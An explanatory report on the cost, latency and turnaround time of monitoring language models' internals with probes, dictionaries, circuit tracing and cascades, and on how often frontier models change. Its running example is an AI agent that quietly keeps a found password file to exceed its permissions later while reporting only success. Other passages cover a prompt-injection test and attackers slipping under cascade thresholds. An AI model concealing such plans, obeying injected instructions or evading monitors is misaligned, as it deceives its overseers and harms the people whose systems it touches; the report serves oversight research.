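# Cost and speed of monitoring a model's internals when frontier models change every few weeks

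## The monitors compared and how often frontier models change

A large language model produces text through a long series of numerical calculations, and anyone who runs the model can record the numbers at every stage. Monitoring a model's internals means using those numbers, as well as the text, to judge what the model is doing, such as whether it is helping with a dangerous request or working towards something its user never asked for. Developers can attach small classifiers that score every response while the model is in service. They can also study one version of the model separately for days or months. Both kinds of work are specific to one set of weights (the billions of numbers that training adjusts), and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic now release models with new weights many times a year.

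Supporters of monitoring models' internals disagree about how to keep up with new models. Some would rely on the classifiers that take little compute. Others would audit each major model in depth, have AI systems do the audits, or delay each release until the auditors have finished.

### What the monitors measure

Suppose a company asks an AI agent, a language model that can run commands, to delete the duplicate files on a shared drive. While doing this, the agent finds a file of passwords and plans to use them in a later task to do something it lacks permission to do. Its closing message, "Done: 412 duplicates removed," is true, and the command log shows no sign of the plan because the agent has not yet acted on it. To find the plan at this point, an investigator has to look inside the model.

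Monitors of a model's internals read its activations. A model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and passes that vector through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer adds something to the vector, drawing on the vectors of earlier tokens, and after the last layer the model converts the result into probabilities for the next token. An activation is the vector at one layer for one token. The agent's plan can affect later behaviour without appearing in any text only if some record of it passes through these vectors. At the token "removed", the activations in the middle layers may carry information about the passwords, although the word has nothing to do with them.

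A probe is a small classifier, often linear, that detects one property from a model's activations. A linear probe computes a score s = w·h + b, where h is the activation, w is a vector of the same length and b is a constant. To build a probe for concealment, researchers collect transcripts where a model conceals something and others where it does not, record the activations, and fit w and b so that concealment gets high scores. During deployment, the probe scores the tokens of each response and flags the response when the result passes a threshold.

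Researchers often summarise a probe by its AUC, the chance that it scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one. The people who answer the alarms care more about the operating point, the pair of false-positive and true-positive rates at the threshold in use. If one response in 10,000 hides a plan, and the probe catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest, then a million responses yield 90 real alarms and about 10,000 false ones.

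Unlike a probe, a dictionary doesn't require anyone to decide in advance what to look for. It is a sparse autoencoder or similar network that approximates each activation h as a sum of learned features, f = ReLU(Eh + c) and ĥ = Df + d, where f may have hundreds of thousands of entries. The network is trained to make ĥ close to h while keeping almost all the entries of f at zero. Each column of D is a feature, which people or other models label by looking at the passages where it is active. On the agent's closing message, an investigator might see features for file deletion and counting, along with one labelled "withholding information". These labels are guesses. The dictionary also misses the part of the activation that differs between h and ĥ, and an investigator can't use it to find the plan if the plan is in that part.

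Circuit tracing goes beyond identifying active features to work out which features led to which others, and to the output, on a particular prompt. An investigator would start from the words "412 duplicates removed", compute how much each earlier feature contributed to them, and follow the strongest links in the resulting graph back towards the point where the agent read the password file. To test the graph, the investigator would suppress the "withholding" feature, run the model again, and check whether the closing message now mentions the passwords. Even a convincing result would explain only this message, and the next prompt would need a new graph.

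Nobody knows how many hidden plans models have, so researchers use an auditing game to test whether these methods can find them. One team trains a model to have a flaw, here the habit of keeping passwords for later use, and gives it to other teams without saying what the flaw is. Those teams look for it with whatever tools the rules allow, and the organisers record who succeeds and how long it takes. Because the flaw is known to exist, the game measures how well the investigators and their tools perform. A deep audit applies the same tools offline to a real model version, so a team that finds nothing can't be sure whether it missed something or there was nothing to find.

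### Latency, turnaround time and cost

Two measures of time matter in comparing these methods, latency and turnaround time. Latency is the delay a monitor adds to a response. It matters most when the monitor has to clear a response before the user sees it. The delay adds up for agents, so a half-second check on each of 200 steps makes the task 100 seconds longer. Turnaround time is the time from receiving a new model version to having a usable check of it. For a probe, that covers recording activations, fitting w and b, choosing a threshold and testing the result on fresh cases. For a deep audit, it covers training the dictionary, labelling the features and carrying out the investigation.

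A monitoring method can be slow to prepare for a new model but fast to run, or the reverse. A dictionary takes long to train, but an engineer can then read a single feature from it quickly. A second language model that reads the agent's messages needs almost no preparation when the agent's model changes, because the messages are still in English, but it may add seconds to every response. Designers therefore often build a cascade, in which a monitor that uses little compute passes only the uncertain cases to one that uses more.

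Money divides in a similar way. If F is the fixed cost, which the developer pays once per version, r the running cost per token, and T the number of tokens the version serves during its life, then the total cost of monitoring that version is

C = F + r × T

and the cost per token is r + F/T. When a developer replaces a version sooner, T falls and the fixed part weighs more.

Some invented figures show the effect. Let a version serve a trillion tokens a week, let a deep study cost $1 million per version and nothing after that, and let a classifier cost nothing up front and 15 cents per million tokens. Over ten weeks the study costs $1 million and the classifier $1.5 million. Over five weeks the study still costs $1 million and the classifier only $750,000. The lines cross at F/r, about 6.7 trillion tokens, a little under seven weeks of service. (The two do different jobs, so the cheaper one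 is not automatically the better buy.)

A check can keep pace only if it takes less time than the interval between versions. If an audit takes ten weeks and a new version arrives every seven, one team falls further behind with each release. Two teams taking alternate versions can audit all of them, but each report still arrives three weeks after the next version. Even if an audit takes only three weeks, a version released on the day the auditors receive it is unaudited for three of its seven weeks as the newest model. The developer can avoid this gap by delaying the release until the audit is finished.

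### How often new versions arrive

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, combines more than 50 benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and has counted how often the top-scoring model changed. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days from its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it on 29 February 2024, the first of 17 models to lead between then and June 2026. Each of the 17 led for less than 100 days, with a median of about seven weeks.

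The count probably overstates the turnover a little, because Epoch ranks models by their point estimates without testing whether the differences are significant. For example, GPT-5 led for 61 days, and the model released 61 days after it in Epoch's table is GPT-5 Pro, from the same company, which scored 150.5 to GPT-5's 150.0. Each score has a confidence interval at least nine points wide. Epoch says several leads would be moderately longer if only significant changes counted.

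A monitoring team also needs to count its own company's new versions, since it must check them whether or not they lead the world. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) described Fable 5 as more capable than any model the company had previously made generally available. Fable 5 scored 0.3 points below GPT-5.5 Pro on Epoch's index and so never took the lead there, but Anthropic's staff still had a new flagship to check.

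The intervals between each company's flagships are therefore the better guide. The dates up to June 2026 come from Epoch's table. Later dates come from OpenAI's list of its releases, the trade blog TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) for GPT-6.2 Astra, and Anthropic's announcements for its own models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) gives only the month, September, but Fable 5.1 must have appeared by the 22nd, when Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) used it as a comparison.

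| Developer | Flagship | Release date | Days since the previous flagship |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1 | 13 November 2025 | |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 28 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 56 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 28 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 49 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 | 9 July 2026 | 77 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 56 |
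| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | 75 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 73 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April 2026 | 70 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | 42 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 12 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 84 to 105 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | 48 to 69 |

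OpenAI's median interval between flagship releases is 56 days. Anthropic's is between 59 and 70, depending on the day in September. Which models count as flagships is partly a judgment call. GPT-5.3 Codex is a coding model, and without it OpenAI took 84 days to get from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4. Either way, two months is a fair estimate of how often one company replaces its top model, and "every few weeks" is somewhat too fast.

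"Every few weeks" is about right when all models are counted together. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and Luna 19 days after GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol a week later, GPT-6.1 Terra 27 days after that, and GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol another 22 days later. Anthropic released at least ten more models in the 350 days after Opus 4.5, or about one every five weeks. These include mid-priced models such as Claude Sonnet 5, which became the default on the Free and Pro plans and so reached many people (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5*, 2026). Google released three Gemini 4 models between 10 and 18 November, by TecAdmin's dates. The shortest gaps matter as much as the median, because a check that takes two weeks would finish within nearly every interval in the table but not the one between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.

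Developers, however, keep old versions available for a while after releasing new ones. TecAdmin gives 9 November 2027 as the earliest retirement date for Fable 5.2. If every flagship stays available for a year and a new one comes out every two months, a developer has about six in service at any time, and each needs its own monitor. Two versions can also answer queries in the same session. At launch, Fable 5 passed queries on some sensitive topics to Opus 4.8, so a probe built only for Fable 5 would have had no activations to read for those answers. An audit that arrives ten weeks after a model's release also has some value, because people are still using the model.

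### What changes from one version to the next

How much monitoring work engineers have to redo for a new version depends on how the developer changed the weights, so they can't judge it from the release date. The simplest option is to try a frozen probe, which engineers trained on an earlier version and apply unchanged. How well it is likely to work varies a good deal with the kind of change.

Quantisation stores each weight in fewer bits, perhaps eight or four instead of sixteen, so the model needs less memory and runs faster. The rounding changes each weight, which shifts each activation slightly. The probe's vector w should still point in roughly the right direction, but responses that scored close to the threshold may cross it.

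In light fine-tuning, engineers train a model further on a modest set of examples to adjust its tone or teach it a format. A common method keeps the original weight matrix W fixed and learns a correction BA, so that W′ = W + BA, where B and A are thin matrices with few parameters. This small change to the weights can have a large effect on behaviour, and the organisers of an auditing game can use it to plant a flaw. A team that measured only how far the weights had moved could mistake the password-keeping agent for a routine update.

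The effects of further reinforcement learning are harder to predict. The model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes whatever scored well more likely. Engineers choose the tasks and the grader but don't specify how the model should do the tasks. If agents that hold on to passwords finish more tasks, training can strengthen that habit and the internal steps that produce it, even if no one intended this. Because training starts from the old weights, the layers and the length of the vectors stay the same, so a frozen probe still produces a score, but that score may become less meaningful as training continues.

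This continuity ends when developers pretrain a new base model. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a network with random weights learns to predict text. The new network may have more layers or longer vectors, in which case the old w does not fit the formula. Even if the sizes match, nothing in training ties a given position in the vector to a given meaning, so the 500th number in the old model and the 500th in the new one have no reason to correspond. Engineers have to retrain both the probe and the dictionary, or learn a translation between the two sets of activations.

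Names and version numbers don't reliably show which of these has happened. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two products as one underlying model with different safeguards, so one dictionary could work for both. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* says those two were made with "similar methods" to Astra's, which leaves open whether any weights are shared. Mint's *ChatGPT 6.2 Astra* reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra costs less than a third as much to run as GPT-6 Astra on one benchmark of professional tasks. Quantisation, a smaller base model, or reinforcement learning that shortens the answers could each contribute to such a saving.

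Dates sometimes help show how much a model has changed between releases. TecAdmin puts the knowledge cutoff of Fable 5.2, the point at which its training text ends, at June 2026, the month Fable 5 came out. Fable 5.2 has almost certainly learned from text that Fable 5 never had, which suggests more than a light fine-tune. The cutoff doesn't show whether Anthropic extended the old base or trained a new one. New bases seem to be rarer than releases. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage from *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) in which Anthropic's chief executive says that the company has put off pretraining its next model from November to January. Any models it releases in the meantime will presumably be built on bases it already has.

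A developer's own staff get new versions more often than the public does. Training software saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, at regular points in a run, and a single run can leave hundreds. Most are never used, but any that are used, inside or outside the company, count as versions. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that agents running "an earlier version of Fable 5.2" moved a critical production service from one programming language to another. Epoch's table lists pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 and an early Claude Mythos Preview. These individual cases do not establish how many checkpoints a company puts to use in a month. If it puts one to use each week, an audit that takes a month would fit within most of the intervals in the table but still be four versions behind inside the company.

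Checkpoints also change the cost calculation. A checkpoint that only a few teams use serves few tokens, so F/T is very high. Even with so few users, a checkpoint running as an agent with access to production systems could do more harm with a stolen password than a public chatbot could. Auditors can get a head start by studying a checkpoint from three weeks before release and have results on release day, but the model that users get will have had three more weeks of training.

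## The case for cheap probes on every response

Probes suit a company that replaces its models often, because they take few resources to prepare for each version and add almost no computation per token. The model has to compute its activations anyway to answer, so a monitor that reads them adds only its own arithmetic. Researchers at Anthropic and at Google DeepMind, whose work led to probes in the public version of Gemini, make this argument for running probes on all traffic and using slower monitors only in cases of doubt. If they are right, probes are practical even for a checkpoint that a few teams use for a week.

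### What a probe adds to the cost of a response

In a model with 70 billion parameters, an activation h might have 8,192 entries. A linear probe computes w·h + b by multiplying each entry by its weight in w, summing the products and adding a constant b, which takes about 16,000 operations per token. The model performs roughly two operations per parameter on every token, or 140 billion, so the probe increases the computation by about one part in ten million, while a separate monitor as large as the model would double it.

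The probe gives one score per token, but engineers need one score for the whole prompt or response. Taking the mean of the token scores is simplest, but it fails when the harmful part is short. Suppose three consecutive tokens in a prompt of 10,000 score 0.9 and the rest score zero. The mean is 0.00027. An exponential moving average that adds half of each new score to half of the running value rises to 0.45, 0.68 and 0.79 over those three tokens. The highest value it reaches becomes the prompt's score, and the extra arithmetic is trivial.

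In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues measured how much accuracy Anthropic would lose by using probes instead of the separate classifiers it had been developing, which are language models trained to recognise dangerous requests. Using Claude 3.5 Haiku to guard Claude 3.5 Sonnet added about 25% to the cost of running Sonnet. The researchers trained probes and separate classifiers on the same set of about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which asked for help with biological weapons. They tested both on harmless prompts and on about 6,500 harmful ones, including 2,500 that outside testers had used to get harmful answers from a model.

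The mean-pooled probe did worse than the smallest separate classifier, which used 0.6% as much compute as the guarded model. The moving-average probe's performance fell between those of classifiers using 2% and 9%. The researchers also retrained a copy of the model's last layer as a classifier, which roughly matched a separate classifier using 25%. Anthropic keeps the design of its models confidential, so the researchers' figure for a probe's compute, 0.1% of the model's, is only illustrative. It is probably a large overestimate for a plain linear probe.

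*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) reports that probes need six orders of magnitude less computation than separate monitoring models. The researchers trained probes on one layer of Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, to recognise conversations where a mistake could do serious harm, such as those about medical treatment. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the training examples, and the researchers tested the probes on six datasets from other sources. The best probes did about as well as separate monitors with 8 to 12 billion parameters. A monitor with 8 billion parameters performs about 16 billion operations per token, a million times as many as a linear probe, which is consistent with the paper's figure.

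Their probes had an average AUC above 0.91 on the test data. But at a 1% false positive rate, the best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes cases, and the best language-model monitor caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither probes nor most of the language models they tried could work alone where a false alarm directly affects a user. The probe also reacted to single words. It marked a question about leaving through an emergency exit with a food delivery as high-stakes, but not after the researchers removed the word "emergency".

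McKenzie and colleagues noticeably raised a probe's AUC by adding 32 labelled conversations from the setting where it would be used. With more of these examples, the probe outperformed a 70-billion-parameter model prompted to do the same job. They changed only the kind of conversation and kept the same model, so the result does not show that 32 examples are enough to move a probe to a new model version. But it suggests that labelling need not be the slow part of the work.

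### Probes in Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of probes for a commercial model. The researchers built probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained the probes on 3,175 examples, nearly all short. The test set included attacks hidden in whole code repositories, in prompts of up to about a million tokens, and attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. Because harmless traffic is much more common than attacks, the researchers weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack in their combined error figure.

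| Monitor | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Rewritten attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% | 6.2% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 14.2% | 8.6% |
| Attention probe, short training prompts | 87.9% | 0.0% | 43.4% | 3.5% |
| Selected probe, short training prompts | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% | 2.6% |
| Attention probe, long training prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 35.5% | 2.4% |
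| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a monitor | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% | 2.0% |

The mean-pooled linear probe missed 99% of the long attacks, as expected, because averaging over a long prompt dilutes the signal. The moving-average probe found nearly all of them but raised false alarms on 13.6% of long harmless prompts. It takes the highest value in the prompt, so a prompt of 900,000 tokens gives it 900,000 chances to score too high. An attention probe learns which tokens to weight more, but it still diluted the signal over very long prompts unless it was trained on them.

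The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected avoids both faults fairly well. It passes each activation through a small neural network, computes an attention-weighted average over every window of ten consecutive tokens, and keeps the highest average. This lets a short attack dominate a window however long the prompt is, while usually preventing a single odd token from doing so. The probe's overall error was slightly higher than that of Gemini 2.5 Flash or Gemini 2.5 Pro, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The small network does roughly a hundred times the arithmetic of a linear probe, which is probably one reason the cost falls by a factor of tens of thousands rather than millions.

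Training on long prompts gave a slightly lower error but cost 22 times as much. At a width of 8,192 and two bytes per number, one layer's activations for a single million-token prompt take up about 16 gigabytes. The full training set would not fit in the researchers' accelerator memory, so they had to keep moving data in and out. A developer pays this cost again each time it refits the probe for a new model version, so a probe that learns from short prompts and works on long ones saves money on every later release.

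Engineers can reuse the same labelled prompts when the model changes. They can feed the prompts to the new version, record its activations and fit the probe again, which also guards against the accuracy a frozen probe may lose. Kramár and colleagues stored the activations on disk and then trained their probes on much smaller machines than Gemini needs. They trained each design 100 times from different random starting points and kept the run that did best on separate validation data, but the choice of design mattered far more than the choice of run. An automated search through about 2,500 designs, in which a language model proposed changes to the code, produced a probe that did about as well as the selected one. Engineers may not need to repeat that search for each release, since only the fitted weights are specific to one version of the model.

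### Passing the doubtful cases to a larger model

Flash missed half as many of the rewritten attacks as the selected probe did, so there is a reason to use a language model where the probe is unsure. Kramár and colleagues built a cascade with two thresholds on the probe's score, τ₁ and τ₂. On a scale from 0 to 1 these might be 0.2 and 0.9. The probe scores the prompt first. If the score is 0.2 or lower, the system lets the prompt through, and if it is 0.9 or higher, the system treats the prompt as an attack. A score in between sends the prompt to the language model, whose verdict is final. The average cost of checking a prompt is

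c = c_probe + f × c_LLM

where f is the share of prompts that fall between the thresholds. With c_probe close to zero, a cascade that sends on 2% of prompts costs about a fiftieth as much as running the language model on all of them.

To choose the thresholds, engineers start by sending a set of labelled prompts to the language model. They then move prompts to the probe from both ends of its score range, treating the lowest scores as harmless and the highest as attacks. At each step, they move prompts from whichever end adds less error per language-model call saved. They stop when the next step would reduce accuracy by more than they are willing to accept, and the scores reached at the two ends become τ₁ and τ₂.

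The error can even fall as the probe takes over, because the probe is right about some prompts that the language model gets wrong. Kramár and colleagues found that a cascade of their probe and Flash had a lower error than Flash alone, at about one-fiftieth of the cost. The error bars at most settings overlap, so it is safer to conclude that the cascade lost no accuracy they could detect. (The setting with the lowest error of all sends more prompts to Flash. The researchers put the share at 8% in one place and about 3% in another.)

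Cunningham and colleagues used a single threshold. Prompts that scored below it passed, and their largest classifier checked the rest. This cut computation more than tenfold with little loss of accuracy. Anthropic later reported in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) that a fuller system, which also checks the model's answers, needs a fortieth of the computation of a baseline classifier that checks every exchange. The fuller system refuses 0.05% of production traffic.

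McKenzie and colleagues treated the cases with scores closest to the median as doubtful, sent them to a second monitor, and averaged the two scores. Running one of their monitors on 40% of cases this way worked as well as running it on all of them. The method worked partly because half of their test conversations were high-stakes, which puts the median near the boundary between the two groups. In real traffic, where perhaps one prompt in 10,000 is harmful, the median prompt is plainly harmless and rereading it with a larger model would add nothing, so thresholds on the score itself are the better choice.

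Attackers can exploit a cascade, since a prompt that scores below τ₁ never reaches the language model. Cunningham and colleagues tested their probes only against attackers who did not know about the probes, and they warn that results could be worse against attackers who do. Kramár and colleagues say that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. Lowering τ₁ is a partial remedy, but it raises f and reduces the saving.

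### What slows a serving system down

Even a monitor that does very little arithmetic delays a response that has to wait for it. A probe that reads the prompt finishes when the model finishes its own pass over the prompt. A probe that reads the answer can score each token while the model produces the next one, whereas a separate classifier needs at least one pass of its own after the text exists. Among their methods for prompts, Cunningham and colleagues found two exceptions, the retrained last layer and a probe that first appends a question to the prompt, both of which make the guarded model do extra work. A cascade delays only the prompts it passes to its next stage.

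Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, timed the capture of activations from one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model. A single pass took about 26 milliseconds, and capturing the activations added no measurable time. With eight requests at once, it added 0.067%. These figures exclude the probe's own calculation, which is even smaller for a linear probe.

Memory is a bigger problem when engineers want many probes or want them to read many layers. Serving software handles many users' requests on one processor and keeps a cache of intermediate results for each request's tokens so far. Anything the monitors store in the same memory leaves room for fewer requests. *GATEWATCH* (Spanioli and David, 2026) measured this effect by attaching 1,000 probes at a time to Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model with 42 layers, in the widely used serving program vLLM. The figures below compare each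 arrangement with the same server running no monitors. The last column gives the increase in 99th-percentile time per token at eight requests per second.

| 1,000 probes of one kind | Throughput | Cache capacity | Rise in slowest token times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, one layer, last token | 98.1% | 99.9% | 0.6% |
| Linear, all layers and tokens, activations stored | 85.1% | 76.5% | not measured |
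| Linear, all layers and tokens, running scores | 95.8% | 99.3% | 8.4% |
| Dictionary features, all layers and tokens | 66.1% | 72.2% | 95.5% |
| GateWatch, all layers and tokens | 97.1% | 99.8% | 5.5% |

A thousand linear probes on one layer reduce the server's throughput by about 2%, so a handful would have little effect. The large loss in the second row occurs because the server stores activations from every layer until the model has finished and only then runs the probes. In the third row, the server adds each layer's contribution to a running score as soon as the layer has run, then discards the activations. This reduces the stored data from 588 kilobytes per request to about four and recovers most of the lost speed. How engineers write the serving code therefore affects speed more than how many operations a probe needs.

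GateWatch replaces the probe's weighted sum with a short logical rule over dictionary features, such as "A or B has been active, and C has not". Each rule uses about four features on average, and GateWatch computes only those, which keeps memory and delay low. An engineer can also read the rule, although the labels on the features may be vague or wrong. Across 24 text-classification tasks, the rules were right 80.5% of the time, compared with 83.8% for the best ordinary probes.

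However, GateWatch needs a dictionary for the version being served. Spanioli and David used ready-made dictionaries for every layer of Gemma-2-9B. A company with a new base model would have to train its own before it could write the first rule, and a monitor that runs in microseconds would then be waiting for one of the slowest steps in a deep audit. Streamed linear probes kept almost as much throughput without this requirement, so for a model that changes every few weeks they look like the better default. (The speed tests used some synthetic rules and randomly weighted probes, and all ran on a single processor, so they say nothing about accuracy on live traffic.)

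### The alarms that people have to read

The case for probes is weakest when people have to review the conversations they flag. A million conversations of 2,000 tokens contain two billion tokens, and a linear probe can score them all with about as much arithmetic as a 70-billion-parameter model spends on 230 tokens. At a 1% false-positive rate, people then have to read 10,000 false alarms. Assuming five minutes for each, this would take about 830 hours, or more than 100 eight-hour days. A company with a million conversations a day would need over 100 reviewers for this one probe. Gao lists human review among the costs that engineers should declare for any alarm system but does not measure it.

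The count is worse for agents, because a monitor that checks every step has many chances to be wrong about one task. Gao gives the relation for a harmless task with n checks, each with a false-positive rate of p. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a probe has a 5% chance of a false alarm on each check, and the errors are independent, a task with ten checks has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. For an agent that takes 200 steps, a 1% rate per step gives 87%. Errors within one task tend to occur together, so the real figures are likely to be lower. Developers can't work out from a per-step rate alone how many tasks people will have to review, so engineers have to set the threshold using results from whole tasks.

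They also need enough harmless cases to set it. Suppose engineers score m independent harmless cases and place the threshold at the highest score. The true false-positive rate exceeds α only if all m cases happened to miss the top-scoring fraction α of harmless traffic, which has a probability of at most (1 − α)ᵐ. To keep that probability below δ they need

m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

Setting a threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate with 95% confidence takes 59 independent harmless cases (m = 59). A 1% rate takes 299, and a 0.1% rate takes 2,995. Collecting these cases is easy for probes on prompts, because engineers can replay old traffic through each new version. For agents, engineers have to rerun the tasks, since the new version may act differently, and a 200-step task counts as only one case. One of Gao's four tests, on agents using business software, had only 23 independent harmless cases,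 too few to set a threshold at 5% or 10%.

A probe with a high AUC can still miss many cases when its threshold is set to keep false positives at a level reviewers can handle. On high-stakes prompts of the kind McKenzie and colleagues studied, Gao combined a probe with a text classifier and reached an AUC of 0.957. At a threshold meant to keep false positives under 5%, this monitor caught 64% of the high-stakes cases. That figure somewhat understates what the monitor can do, because the threshold was based on only 69 harmless cases and was so cautious that the monitor flagged just 0.7% of harmless prompts. More calibration data would let engineers lower the threshold and catch more high-stakes cases.

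Supporters of probes can answer much of this with the cascade. If a language model reads the 10,000 alerts first and correctly dismisses 95% of them, people have 500 left to review. The model will also dismiss some real cases, so the developer has to measure the miss rate of the two stages together. For misuse, the system can often refuse the request instead of sending it to a reviewer. A wrong refusal annoys the user, so Anthropic's refusal rate of 0.05% matters as much as its reduction in computation.

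### Misuse by users and deception by the model

Most of the production evidence concerns misuse by users, not deception by the model. Kramár and colleagues looked for requests about cyberattacks, and Cunningham and colleagues looked for requests about biological weapons. In both cases the probe read only the prompt. The agent that finds a file of passwords while deleting duplicates would correctly pass such a check, because its user asked for something harmless. A probe on the agent's own tokens would take just as little compute to run, but engineers would need examples of the model concealing something to train it. Real examples are harder to collect than dangerous requests, which engineers can write by the thousand, and a probe trained on staged examples may have blind spots.

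Gao's test with AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks on agents, comes closer to monitoring what a model is about to do. A 7-billion-parameter agent read tool output in which an attacker had planted an instruction. Probes then had to predict from the agent's activations, before its next step, whether it would carry out the instruction. One probe had an AUC of 0.92 on single attempts. But at a threshold set to allow 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the attacker at least once in ten attempts. A second probe caught two. When Gao set the second probe's threshold for 10% false alarms, the actual rate was 18.7%.

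The test covered one small model, one layer and one kind of attack, with slightly fewer positive cases than Gao's minimum, so it doesn't show that probes fail on agents in general. It was also easier in one respect than finding the password plan, because the hostile instruction was in text the agent had just read, where a text-only monitor could also look for it.

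## The case for deep audits before each major release

Engineers can train a probe only for a fault they have already thought of. If nobody at the company has imagined that an agent might keep passwords for later use, nobody will collect transcripts of agents doing so, and there will be no probe to detect it. Anthropic's interpretability and alignment-audit teams want people to study each major model before release and look for faults nobody has anticipated.

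Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), compares the audit he wants to a brain scan. It would be very likely to find a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power and weaknesses that let users get round the model's safeguards. Developers would scan a model, adjust its training and scan it again. Amodei expects such audits to become a key part of how Anthropic tests and deploys its most capable models. He considers behavioural tests unreliable for finding deceit, because a deceitful model could also deceive its testers.

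An audit of this kind needs tools that can find things the auditors weren't looking for. Dictionaries can do this in principle, and Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024) reports that they revealed structure the researchers had not predicted. For example, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". They found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, although they had expected it to improvise and find its rhyme at the last word. Suppressing those features at the line break and strengthening one for "green" changed the odds of the final word, while the same intervention at other tokens had no effect.

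The plan for a rhyme was harmless, but like the agent's plan for the passwords, it was in the activations before it appeared in any text. The researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They can't tell whether the model had no plan in the other half or their features missed it.

Amodei describes the brain scan as a goal. He says Anthropic wants interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027, and he would bet strongly on it becoming a sophisticated and reliable diagnostic tool within five to ten years. Until then, auditors have to work with dictionaries, circuit tracing and their own judgment.

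### What it takes to train a dictionary

The best public record of the cost comes from Google DeepMind, which has twice trained dictionaries for a whole family of open models. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, describe the first set, for the Gemma 2 models. Their dictionaries have the usual encoder and decoder, f = σ(Eh + c) and ĥ = Df + d, with σ in place of ReLU. The function σ sets an entry to zero if it falls below a threshold and otherwise leaves it alone. Each feature has its own threshold, which training adjusts along with E, D, c and d to minimise

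L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖f‖₀

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. In the second, ‖f‖₀ is the number of active features, and λ sets the penalty for each one. A large λ leaves fewer features for an investigator to read at each token but makes the reconstruction worse. Lieberum and colleagues trained several dictionaries with different values of λ for each place in the model, which is why they released more than 2,000 dictionaries, although the main release has just over 400.

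A dictionary may also miss what an auditor most wants to find, because training minimises the average of the loss L over all the training tokens. A feature that is active on one token in a billion, or about eight times in 8 billion tokens of training text, hardly affects that average, however dangerous it is. Auditors can improve their chances by training on transcripts of agents at work instead of ordinary web text, but they would still need some transcripts that contain the behaviour they are looking for.

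The compute needed for training depends on the size of E and D. For activations with n entries and a dictionary of M features, E and D together hold 2Mn numbers. Training takes about six operations per number for each token, two to compute the reconstruction and four to work out how to improve it, or about 12 × M × n operations per token in total. The table shows this calculation for one dictionary at one layer of Gemma 2 9B (9 billion parameters) and compares each input with something the developers reported separately.

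| Input | Value | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Entries per activation, n | 3,584 | At 4 bytes per entry, 8 billion activations fill 104 tebibytes (TiB). Lieberum and colleagues report about 100. |
| Features, M | 131,072 | This is the larger of the two widths they trained at every layer. |
| Training tokens | 8 billion | They used this number for every dictionary of this width. |
| Operations per token, 12Mn | 5.6 billion | At the training speed they report, this means their chips ran at 52% of peak. They put it at 50.8%. |
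| Pretraining of Gemma 2 9B | 6 × 9 billion parameters × 8 trillion tokens = 4.3 × 10²³ operations | Google DeepMind puts the whole set at about 15% of this, or 6.5 × 10²². Lieberum and colleagues put it at over 20% of GPT-3's 3.1 × 10²³, or 6.3 × 10²². |

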